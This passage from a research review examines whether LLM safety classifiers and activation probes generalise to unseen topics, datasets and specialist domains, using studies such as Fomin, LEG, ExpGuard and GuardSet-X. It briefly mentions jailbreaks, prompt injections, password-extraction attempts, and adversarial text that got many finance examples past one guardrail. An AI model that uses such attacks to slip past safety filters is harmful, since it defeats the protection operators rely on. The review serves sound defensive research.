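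*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar threshold failures in signals used to decide when to make a language model more cautious. One existing method, CAST, compares a score from a single layer with a fixed threshold. On Llama-3.1, it classified many ordinary maths problems as harmful. Another, Latent Guard, measures how close a prompt is to typical harmful and harmless examples, and it missed many harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets.

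Kwon and colleagues' own signal separated the maths problems from the harmful prompts more consistently. It measures how closely the activations point in a "refusal direction", averaged over all layers, with zero as the threshold. Averaging may make the signal less dependent on any one layer. But they present the comparison only as a plot, and the two groups of prompts differ greatly in content. The signal also measures the model's inclination to refuse, so it could miss a dangerous request in a domain where the model never learned to refuse. A model shouldn't refuse the question about ibuprofen, so refusal is a poor guide to that question's stakes.

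A more powerful classifier won't necessarily transfer better. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained two classifiers on the activations of Mistral-7B. A small network that received only the last token's activations flagged 87% of unsafe prompts and about 1% of harmless exam questions. A larger network that received the whole sequence of activations flagged 95% of the unsafe prompts but 15% of the exam questions. The unsafe prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the comparison tests transfer only to unfamiliar harmless text.

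### Stakes or domain?

A high-stakes probe may have learned to recognise medicine, law and finance instead of stakes, because activations also separate domains. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues found this separation in curves showing how widely the last token's activations vary at each layer. They tried several datasets and question formats for each of three domains in Phi-3-mini, a small model with 32 layers. The curves varied in the early layers, particularly for law, but stabilised from about layer 16. Mistral-7B behaved similarly, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues could detect unsafe prompts in that model from about layer 15. Information about domain and about safety both seem to be available from about the middle of the model, so choosing a different layer probably wouldn't separate them.

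It is less clear how accurately one can read the domain from these activations. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each question to a domain, then sent the question to the model that had done best in that domain. This raised average accuracy by 12.3% compared with always using the model designated for the question's actual domain. But a classifier that identified every domain correctly would have chosen the same models as this baseline and gained nothing. The improvement must have come from questions that the classifier assigned to a different domain, so it is not evidence of accurate domain recognition. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues also warn that the patterns might not carry over to other datasets from the same domain, and they tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

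McKenzie and colleagues' results show that their probe does more than recognise high-risk domains such as medicine. The two texts in each training pair share a topic, so the topic gave the probe little help in telling high stakes from low. Two of the four development sets are entirely medical, and a probe that only recognised medicine would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on them. The attention probe averaged more than 0.95 across all four sets, so its average on the two medical ones must have been above 0.90. It evidently distinguished more serious medical texts from less serious ones, although it may have done so partly by recognising subjects within medicine, such as surgery.

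These results also don't exclude the possibility that a probe trained on 44 topics learns many separate signals, such as bleeding in medicine and dumped chemicals in environmental questions. Such a probe would do well on all the familiar topics but have no learned signal to use in a new one.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A suitable experiment would need high-stakes and low-stakes texts in every domain, including trivial questions about medicine and serious ones about cookery. "Is it safe to eat home-canned beans from a bulging jar?" would be a good cookery example, because the jar may contain botulinum toxin. The researchers would train a probe on every domain except cookery and then make three comparisons. The explanations predict different AUROCs:

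| What the probe has learned | High against low stakes in medicine | High against low stakes in cookery | High-stakes cookery against low-stakes medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a general signal of stakes | High | High | High |
| Only the domain | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| A separate signal for each domain | High | About 0.5 | Unclear |
| A general signal and the domain | High | High | Lower than within either domain |

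The prediction below 0.5 assumes that the probe associates medicine with high stakes. The outcome in the last row seems most likely for current probes, because the domain so strongly affected Kamiński and colleagues' thresholds.

McKenzie and colleagues' public dataset would be a convenient place to start, because they generated it from a list of topics. Leaving out one topic at a time would be too easy a test, because the list has overlapping entries, such as "Medical, Healthcare and well-being" and "Health and Wellness", or "Law" and "Law and Justice". A probe could learn about the missing topic from the similar one. Researchers would have to remove whole groups of related topics and search the remaining data for stray examples of them. They should also get some texts and labels from people, to check that the probe isn't relying on patterns specific to GPT-4o.

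Researchers could also adapt Kamiński and colleagues' subtraction method. They would estimate the average activations for each domain, subtract that average from the activations of each text in the domain, and train a new probe on the remainder. If the probe still ranked texts well in the missing domain, it couldn't be relying on the domain averages. Basing the subtraction on domain labels would be safer than basing it on words, because words such as "overdose" indicate stakes as well as subject, and removing their influence could destroy the signal researchers are looking for.

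The researchers should also apply one threshold to all domains and compare the false positive rates. A probe might rank the cooking questions perfectly by stakes and still wrongly flag every question about why doctors listen to the lungs. The probe would then contain a general signal of stakes, but an operator would need a domain label to use it.

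## Does a classifier catch kinds of harm that were missing from its training data?

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested a safety classifier called LEG by removing topics from its training data, which McKenzie and colleagues did not do with their probes. LEG labels a prompt "safe" or "unsafe" and marks the words that explain its verdict. They trained it on WildGuardMix, whose unsafe prompts carry topic labels such as violence or fraud. LEG never received these labels, so Islam and Surdeanu could use them to delete whole topics without otherwise changing the training.

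### Four missing topics

They chose four topics at random, deleted every training example with one of those labels, trained LEG again and tested it on the missing topics. They report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Since only unsafe prompts have topic labels, the test prompts for each topic should all be unsafe. No flag can then be wrong, so precision is 1 and the formula becomes $F_1 = 2R/(1+R)$. Solving for $R$ gives the recall figures in the table:

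| Topic | F1, all topics in training | F1, topic missing | Recall, all topics | Recall, topic missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Copyright | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

F1 understates how poorly LEG did on copyright. Its score of 62.2 means that it missed more than half of the copyright prompts, though Islam and Surdeanu call the score reasonable for an unseen topic.

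The number of test prompts per topic isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the scores. If each score comes from a single training run, the smallest number of copyright prompts that fits both scores is 31. LEG would then have caught 24 of them with full training and 14 when copyright was left out. The fraud scores fit 60 prompts, with 49 caught after full training and 48 when fraud was left out. The violence scores fit about 40, with one missed after full training and none when violence was left out. On these estimates, only the copyright result changed by more than one prompt.

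The test also can't show whether the retrained classifier raised more false alarms, because a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on all four topics.

### How unseen were the topics?

The disinformation test barely tested an unseen topic. The deleted label covers false information and disinformation campaigns, but the training data still had a label for misinformation that causes material harm. The deleted fraud label also covers help with illegal activities, so it overlaps with cyberattacks, which stayed in the training data. For violence, the closest remaining topics were hate speech and a label that combines defamation with encouraging unsafe actions. For copyright, they were private and sensitive information. These also concern material that the user has no right to, but a request for someone's home address doesn't look much like a request for the text of a novel.

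Some prompts about the deleted topics may have stayed in the training data under other labels. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report that language models wrote most of the dataset's harmful prompts from a list of topics, but 944 came from chat logs and 2,130 from older collections of human-written prompts. The prompts from these two sources probably include many about violence and fraud, and deleting by topic would miss any labeled "others". Islam and Surdeanu don't mention searching for such prompts.

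The prompts about the missing topics were also generated in the same way as the rest. GPT-4 received one standard instruction, to write three requests that a language model should refuse, and only the topic and its description changed. The harmless prompts came from a different instruction, so harmful and harmless prompts may differ in style whatever their subject. Rao and colleagues then disguised many prompts of both kinds with tricks taken from real attempts to get around safety rules. LEG was therefore tested on new topics in a familiar form, which is much easier than detecting a new danger described by a new group of users.

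### Why copyright was different

Requests that violate copyright tend to lack alarming words. Someone who wants the full text of a recent novel can ask for it in the same words as someone who wants a poem from 1820. Consistent with this, LEG had an F1 of only 47.7 for marking the unsafe words in copyright prompts, even though its training data included copyright. Its F1 was at least 67.6 for every other topic.

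LEG depends on the words it marks. Islam and Surdeanu masked the three words in each prompt that LEG had marked most confidently, then ran the classifier again. The F1 score of the 86-million-parameter version fell from 87 to 77 on WildGuardMix and from 84 to 47 on AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. LEG's training may strengthen this dependence because it penalizes mistakes more heavily on words that usually appear in prompts with the same label.

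Islam and Surdeanu argue from the results on missing topics that LEG has learned general signals of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the words of particular topics. That may be partly right, but words like "steal" and "kill" appear in many topics, so shared vocabulary would also explain why LEG still caught fraud and violence. LEG doesn't simply react to such words, since it flagged only 5.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. However, WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories, so LEG had been trained on similar prompts.

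The deletion may also have made copyright harder for LEG to classify than an unknown topic would be. Rao and colleagues' harmless examples include questions close to copyright, such as whether a student may write a sequel to a favourite book for a class. If Islam and Surdeanu deleted only unsafe prompts, these examples stayed in, so LEG was trained on the subject almost only in harmless form and could have learned that copyright is safe. But WildGuardMix also has harmless prompts with violent words, and recall on violence didn't fall, so this can't be the whole explanation.

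### Whole datasets held out

LEG's other results suggest that a new dataset can be harder than a new topic. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, the same version of LEG scored an F1 of 69 after training on ToxicChat itself, but only 55 after training on WildGuardMix. On AEGIS2.0, the corresponding scores were 87 and 82. That drop is smaller partly because about 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts use nearly the same words as some prompt in WildGuardMix. Datasets also differ in what they count as unsafe, which may explain some of the errors.

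Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined this problem with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" is broader here than in most work on safety classifiers. It covers direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email or document for the model to follow), and attempts to extract secret information such as a password. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and evaluated them in two ways.

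Ordinary cross-validation mixes the prompts from all the datasets, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.996 on this test. When each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing, the AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, AUROC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

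Results varied widely around the average. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, although both consist of requests for harmful content. The probe on Llama caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of it.

Part of the loss occurs because scores aren't comparable between datasets, a problem Kamiński and colleagues also found between domains. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But the ranking within some datasets was also poor, so separate thresholds wouldn't have closed the gap. Among the six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

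### Features that depend on one dataset

Cross-validation overstates performance here because a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that recognises emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, can label them harmless without further analysis. Datasets are also easy to tell apart, as a classifier trained to identify them was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

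To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as role-play or an email header. A linear classifier then gives feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset $i$, which gives new weights $w_j^{(-i)}$, and defined the feature's retention as

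$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Retention is the share of a feature's weight that survives the most damaging removal. Here is an invented example with three datasets, where a positive weight counts towards "malicious":

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without emails | Without attack set A | Without attack set B | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore safety rules | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
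| Email header | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Text in capitals | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The first feature keeps most of its weight no matter which data is left out of training. The classifier treats the email header as a sign of safety almost entirely because of one collection of harmless emails. It treats capitals as a sign of harm only because attack set A is full of them, and without that set it treats them as a sign of safety.

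Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were on Gemma (44%). The share depends on the choice of cut-off, and on Llama it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they would have looked like good evidence to anyone who checked only how often they occur.

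However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is accidental. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, then without that dataset the classifier has no reason to give weight to a feature that detects them. The feature's retention will be low even though it detects a real attack. Mosscap, a large set of password-extraction attempts, accounted for more of the shortcuts than any other dataset Fomin lists. When only one dataset covers a danger, retention can't distinguish a shortcut from real knowledge that only that dataset provides.

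Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and another experiment suggests that they don't cause it alone. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carry much the same information.

### Fixes that didn't work

Fomin tried seven ways of making the classifier less dependent on particular datasets. The changes are in accuracy on held-out datasets, which was about 82% for the main probe:

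| Fix | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if its internal features reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| The same with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
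| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap, although accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable. The penalty in the first row also had unstable effects, raising accuracy by 13 points on one set of injections but lowering it by 9 on Mosscap.

The second fix, removing the directions that identify datasets, reduced accuracy more than removing 16 random directions, which changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The dataset directions evidently also help to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Removing them improved detection of one set of email attacks by 21 points and worsened detection of InjecAgent by 34. A developer who doesn't know which kind of attack will come next therefore can't tell whether the fix will help or hurt.

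Most of these fixes used labels identifying the dataset each prompt came from, which a classifier without domain labels would not have. Such labels are enough in Lin and colleagues' two-feature example, but real datasets differ in many ways at once, and the labels were not enough for the methods Fomin tried. He tuned those methods only moderately and didn't try invariant risk minimization, the method that succeeded in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so a better method may exist.

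### Missing datasets and missing categories

Holding out HarmBench still leaves AdvBench in training, so the classifier has seen other direct requests for harmful content. Fomin therefore also held out entire categories:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset missing | Accuracy, whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in documents or tool output | 62.3% | 61.6% |
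| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Detection of direct harmful requests fell sharply when the whole category was left out of training. AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the activations (their average similarity is 0.625, compared with 0.550 to other datasets), so training on one had improved detection of the other. In the other two malicious categories, training on one dataset had hardly improved detection of the others. Detection of one set of email attacks even rose by about 10 points when the other injection datasets were left out too.

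Overall, the AUROC fell by 8.4 points when a dataset was missing from the training data, and by only another 2.8 when its whole category was missing. Islam and Surdeanu's results therefore look optimistic, because they removed topics but still tested LEG on prompts from the dataset it had trained on. A fairer test would remove prompts about violence from the training data and then test the classifier on prompts about violence from another source.

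Fomin's categories group attacks by how they work, not by topic, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a probe would handle an unfamiliar subject. A direct request and a jailbreak can both be about explosives, so a classifier trained without direct requests may still have seen many examples about explosives. The fall to 44.6% shows that a probe can fail when people ask in a different way, even if the subject is familiar.

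### A danger that no list names

Existing filters are best at detecting what their developers trained them to find. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the direct harmful requests but only 15.2% of the attempts to extract a password, which its safety policy wasn't written to cover. Naming a danger in the instruction can help considerably. Llama-3.1-8B caught 11% of the hidden injections when given a general instruction for judging prompts. An instruction that named this kind of attack caught 23.5% and lowered false alarms from 1.4% to 0.5%. Three worked examples raised detection to 46%, with false alarms at 3.5%.

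Nobody can name a danger that they haven't thought of. Mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria, are a real example. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in a 299-page report that creating them could be catastrophic. *Can large language models identify novel threats part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan to test whether a language model would refuse to help with a danger that official lists don't yet include. It suggests several ways a model might recognise one, including alarming words, resemblance to a known category, and reasoning about the consequences. The post doesn't report any results.

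*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment run before the warning became public. Twelve people with graduate training in biology predicted what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two had only the web. After an hour, answers averaged 28.5 out of 100 in the group with Claude and 43.5 in the web-only group. An old magazine article on a related idea scored 36. The people using Claude evidently didn't learn of the danger from it.

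Esvelt, a co-author of the report, then questioned the models himself while trying not to give anything away. Sonnet's summary scored 80. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 5 and kept answering that the bacteria couldn't survive anywhere. Sonnet could therefore work out the danger, but only when someone who already knew about it kept asking it for examples and prompting it to reconsider. Esvelt admits that he may have given hints in his questions, and regards the experiment as a case study.

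A safety classifier works under worse conditions than Sonnet did in Esvelt's test. It normally reads a text once, without being asked to reconsider, and is often much smaller than the model it guards. But its task is easier, because it only has to flag suspicious text for review, whereas Esvelt's scoring required correct predictions and the reasons for them. Newer models might well do better than Sonnet, but testing them on mirror bacteria would no longer show this, because the warning is public and may be in their training data.

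A classifier with broad domain labels might have done better here than one without labels. OpenAI's topical classifier would probably recognise a request about mirror bacteria as biology, and the taxonomy's rule on self-replicating agents seems to cover these bacteria without naming them. Domain labels can therefore help catch a new danger in a familiar domain, but only if the rules for that domain describe effects instead of listing known agents.

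### What predicts transfer

A classifier might catch a new kind of harm because it resembles the training topics, because it shares their vocabulary, or because the classifier has learned a general notion of harm. Islam and Surdeanu's four topics can't distinguish these explanations. Disinformation, fraud and violence closely resemble topics in the training data, probably share many alarming words with them, and clearly hurt people. Copyright violations are unlike the other topics and use ordinary words. They also infringe a legal right without injuring anyone, so a classifier that had learned to recognise injury would miss them too.

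Fomin's results suggest that simple probes, at least, don't learn a general notion of harm. A probe trained on AdvBench missed more than half of HarmBench, which should have been easy to detect if the probe had learned such a notion. The model did contain some of the relevant information, because a probe on a later token caught 65%. But that probe did much worse on one set of email attacks, where its recall was 29% instead of 71%.

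On this evidence, similarity to the training data is the best of the three predictors, if it is judged by the texts themselves and not by their category name. AdvBench and HarmBench had similar activations, and training on either one improved detection on the other, while datasets that shared only a category often didn't have this effect. Similarity is still only a rough guide, since the probe did much better on AdvBench than on HarmBench. Shared vocabulary probably explains part of the similarity, but nobody has yet measured how much.

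## What do general classifiers miss in finance, medicine and law?

A classifier can miss a familiar kind of harm when it hasn't learned what a specialist term means. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for ways to make risky assets look safer than they are. Fraud is a standard harm category, and most general classifiers are trained on many examples of it, but one that has learned only the everyday meaning of "haircut" is unlikely to flag this request.

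### How Choi and colleagues built their dataset

ExpGuard is a classifier for finance, medicine and law, trained on a purpose-built dataset. To find specialist terms, Choi and colleagues collected the titles of Wikipedia pages on the three subjects, more than 600,000 on finance alone. They removed the names of people, places and organisations, then used GPT-4o to pick out terms that someone could use in a harmful request. Three people voted on each remaining term, which left 989 terms from finance, 1,012 from medicine and 645 from law.

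Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o each term with the summary of its Wikipedia page and had it write harmful and harmless prompts about the term. For the harmful ones, they told it to use technical language instead of openly harmful words. Three other language models then assigned each prompt to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of the three models chose the same category and the result matched what GPT-4o had been asked to write. After removing near-duplicates, they had 22,182 prompts from the three domains. They added 36,746 general prompts from older safety datasets and real chatbot conversations, for a total of 58,928. Some prompts also have answers, which are either refusals or attempts to help.

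The test set has 2,275 of the domain prompts, with 964 from finance, 771 from medicine and 540 from law. Experts checked only the finance part, although Choi and colleagues describe the test set as annotated by experts. These experts were three co-authors of the paper who work at a bank, and they could see the models' label while choosing their own. Their labels agreed closely with the models', with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses.

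This is weaker support for the medical labels than Choi and colleagues suggest. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance prompts but only 50% of the medical ones, so the medical labels most needed an expert's review, but no expert reviewed them. The bank employees also marked a prompt as unsafe only if it clearly asked for something illegal or for a way around the law. That rule would not work in medicine, where 27% of the harmful prompts are in the category "unqualified professional advice". For instance, two of the three models chose this category for a question about how to perform a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome, and a doctor might well disagree.

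### Results in the three domains

The table gives F1 scores on the test set for prompts and for responses. Aegis-Guard Defensive is a version of Nvidia's classifier that treats borderline cases as unsafe.

| Classifier | Prompts: finance | Prompts: medicine | Prompts: law | Responses: finance | Responses: medicine | Responses: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |
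| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

General classifiers vary widely in how well they detect harmful prompts in finance, medicine and law. WildGuard, one of the better ones, caught about three quarters of them, and 61% of the test prompts were easy enough that four general classifiers all got them right. Many of the harmful prompts contain a verb such as "evade", "conceal" or "manipulate", which suggests deception whatever the subject. A classifier could flag a request to evade "regulatory call monitoring" based on the verb alone.

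Medicine was the hardest domain for WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and ExpGuard. One reason may be that dangerous medical requests need not involve deception. Choi and colleagues include a request for steps to give an intravenous feeding solution as an enema, which could cause an infection. Nothing in the request's form or verbs shows that it is dangerous, so a classifier has to know what the solution is for.

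### What the domain data contributed

Choi and colleagues also trained a version of ExpGuard without the domain data. Its F1 on the test prompts was 85.3, compared with 93.3 for the full version and 84.4 for WildGuard, so nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts came from the domain data. The lead doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. With the false positive rate held at 1%, ExpGuard caught 86% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 67%.

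The domain data made almost no difference on responses. ExpGuard scored 92.7 with it and 92.0 without it, a smaller gap than between repeated training runs of the full version. This may be because jargon matters less in responses, since an answer that explains how to hide a haircut also makes clear what the user is hiding. ExpGuard's 15-point lead over WildGuard must have causes other than the domain data. One is that ExpGuard flags responses more readily, with a false positive rate of 6.8% compared with WildGuard's 1.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, both caught 64% of harmful responses, and WildGuard did slightly better in medicine and law. ExpGuard may also have benefited from training on answers by the same models that wrote the test answers.

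ExpGuard's gain on prompts may not be entirely due to knowledge of finance, medicine and law. The training and test prompts came from the same list of terms and the same instructions to GPT-4o, which gave "List tools for bypassing Z" as a pattern for harmful prompts and "Define X using Y" as one for harmless prompts. Choi and colleagues varied the wording with 100 opening phrases, but ExpGuard could still have learned differences in form between harmful and harmless prompts that exist only in this dataset. Even a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6 on the prompts, more than any of the larger general classifiers. This could mean that good domain data matters more than size, or that the test is easy for any classifier trained on similar prompts. Training on finance and law and testing on medical prompts from another source would help to decide between these explanations.

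Some general classifiers evidently react to a prompt's form. When Choi and colleagues disguised harmful prompts from the three domains with known jailbreak methods, including one that uses ciphers, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard flagged more of them than before. Choi and colleagues suspect that these classifiers missed the harm in the original wording but treated the disguise as a sign of an attack. An ordinary customer who asks a dangerous question in plain professional language would not trigger this reaction.

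### A benchmark based on written policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on a broader range of domains in *GuardSet-X*. The benchmark, also published as *PolyGuard*, covers social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation, but not medicine. They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as the conduct rules of bar associations and a US Treasury review of AI in finance. GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that break a given rule, and harmless texts on the same topic that follow it. The dataset has over 100,000 examples.

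The harmless counterparts make this a hard test, because a classifier can't do well by reacting to the topic. In finance, the results ranged from very good to useless:

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 90.4 | 86.0% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 77.1% | 1% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 85.9 | 75.6% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.6 | 82.8% | 74% |
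| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 60.6% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 49.6 | 49.0% | 49% |
| OpenAI OmniMod | 16.6 | 9.1% | about 1% |
| OpenAI TextMod | 0.0 | 0.0% | unknown |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.0% | unknown |

The last column assumes that half of the texts are harmful, as the construction in pairs implies. With recall $R$, the false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - R - 1$$

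On this calculation, Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless finance texts as often as harmful ones, which is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 2 had high recall only because it flagged most texts. In law, it flagged about 92% of the harmless texts and 87% of the harmful ones. This may be because the models' hazard list includes specialised advice, and they apply that category to almost any text about money or law. The category would then work like a crude domain label, making the classifier stricter in finance and law without helping it distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The averages for each domain can't confirm this.

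These models are exceptions. Overall, classifiers miss harmful texts more often than they raise false alarms. On social media, for example, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%. Performance also varied greatly between risk categories within a domain. For texts based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech but only 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity, a weakness that can't be seen from the social media average alone.

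Newer versions of Llama Guard did not steadily improve in finance. F1 rose from 23.7 in version 1 to 64.6 in version 2, fell to 49.6 in version 3 (the larger model), then rose to 58.5 in version 4. On Instagram's rules, the average rose from 29.4 in version 1 to 60.5 in version 4, mostly because of categories that earlier versions had neglected. This comparison and Choi and colleagues' cover general classifiers released by 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

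High scores on ordinary texts also don't guarantee resistance to attacks. The larger Granite Guardian model had an F1 of 85.0 in finance, but adding text designed to mislead classifiers got 84% of the attacked finance examples past it. The same kind of attack worked on WildGuard in fewer than 4% of cases. In tests based on the EU's AI Act, attacks succeeded less often on practices that the law bans than on less strictly regulated risks such as market manipulation. This is at most weak evidence that classifiers are sensitive to stakes without labels, because banned practices may simply be easier to recognise, as Kang and colleagues suggest, and legal severity is only a rough guide to potential damage.

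### What an F1 of zero means

An F1 of zero, allowing for rounding, means the service correctly flagged none or almost none of the harmful finance texts. A bank that used Azure Content Safety or OpenAI TextMod as its only filter would have had little or no protection against requests like these.

The services do better on the kinds of content they were built to detect. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Azure had an F1 of 80.6 and OpenAI's moderation service 79.0 on a public dataset of content such as hate, violence and self-harm. None of that dataset's eight categories covers insider trading or money laundering, and a polite question about offshore accounts contains no threats or abuse for the services to flag. Their zero on finance texts doesn't show whether they raise false alarms, because a service that never flags anything also scores zero. It also doesn't show that the underlying model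 can't tell harmful finance texts from harmless ones, because Kang and colleagues used only the services' final verdicts, not the scores behind them.

In such cases, the classifier may lack a rule rather than knowledge. Some classifiers receive the policy together with the text, so an operator could add a rule about insider trading without naming the domain of each text. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach.

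### Too much of one domain

Classifiers trained on a single domain can instead raise too many false alarms on other subjects. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector developed at IBM and trained on 40,000 Reddit posts, some from a forum about suicide and the rest from a forum for teenagers. On new posts from the two forums, it had a recall of 96% and a precision of 98%. When it screened language model prompts and answers on a wide range of subjects, most of its alarms were false, which is why Zhang and Ren call such detectors almost unusable.

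Their percentages make it possible to work out the number of errors in 20,000 logged prompts and answers, 89 of which concerned self-harm:

| Version | Caught, of 89 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 32 | 74 | 36% | 30% |
| Retrained, with a third class for general text | 83 | 18 | 93% | 82% |
| Retrained, with two classes | 85 | 28 | 96% | 75% |

The original detector's false positive rate fell from 1.8% on Reddit to 0.4% on the logs, but its precision also fell sharply because self-harm was so rare in the logs. With the same error rates as on Reddit, it would have caught about 85 of the 89 self-harm texts and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of 20%. Its more serious failure was missing 57 of the 89 texts.

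Zhang and Ren suggest two causes: language models write differently from people, and the logs cover far more subjects than the two forums. To test the effect of style, they had another model paraphrase the Reddit posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate barely changed. However, one of the two paraphrases they print leaves out the writer's sentences about being lonely, so lost content may explain some of the new misses.

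The remedy was again more suitable data. Zhang and Ren ran the detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and retrained it with the false alarms as examples of "neutral" text. According to *OneShield* (2025), which describes the system that runs the detector, the new training data also included correctly flagged texts from the logs. The detector improved a lot, but the new training data and the test data come from the same logs, so the improvement may not carry over to another company's users.

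### Domain knowledge or domain labels?

These gaps do not show that a classifier needs domain labels, because it can learn from examples in finance or medicine without being given the domain of each text. ExpGuard was trained this way. It receives the text and a list of 13 harm categories, which is the same for every domain, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Its training used the same format. Choi and colleagues had to choose the three domains to create the data, but the classifier never receives a text's domain as input.

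Classifying the haircut request correctly takes financial knowledge. The words "asset evaluations" already show that the subject is finance, and adding the label "finance" wouldn't explain what a haircut is. A label could help by sending the text to a specialised classifier, as OpenAI's topical classifier does with biology, but someone would still have to train that classifier on finance.

Zhang and Ren's two retrained detectors allow a rough comparison between the effects of data and labels. One had a separate class for general text, which is close to a label for "outside this domain", and the other treated everything except self-harm alike. Their results differed by two texts caught and ten false alarms, but each caught more than 50 texts that the original detector had missed. The extra class seems to have mattered much less than the new data, although the two-class version also left out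 the posts by teenagers, which muddies the comparison. A better experiment would train four versions of the same classifier, with and without domain data and with and without a domain label.

Domain data, like labels, cover only the domains a developer has thought of. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how ExpGuard performs in other specialised fields.

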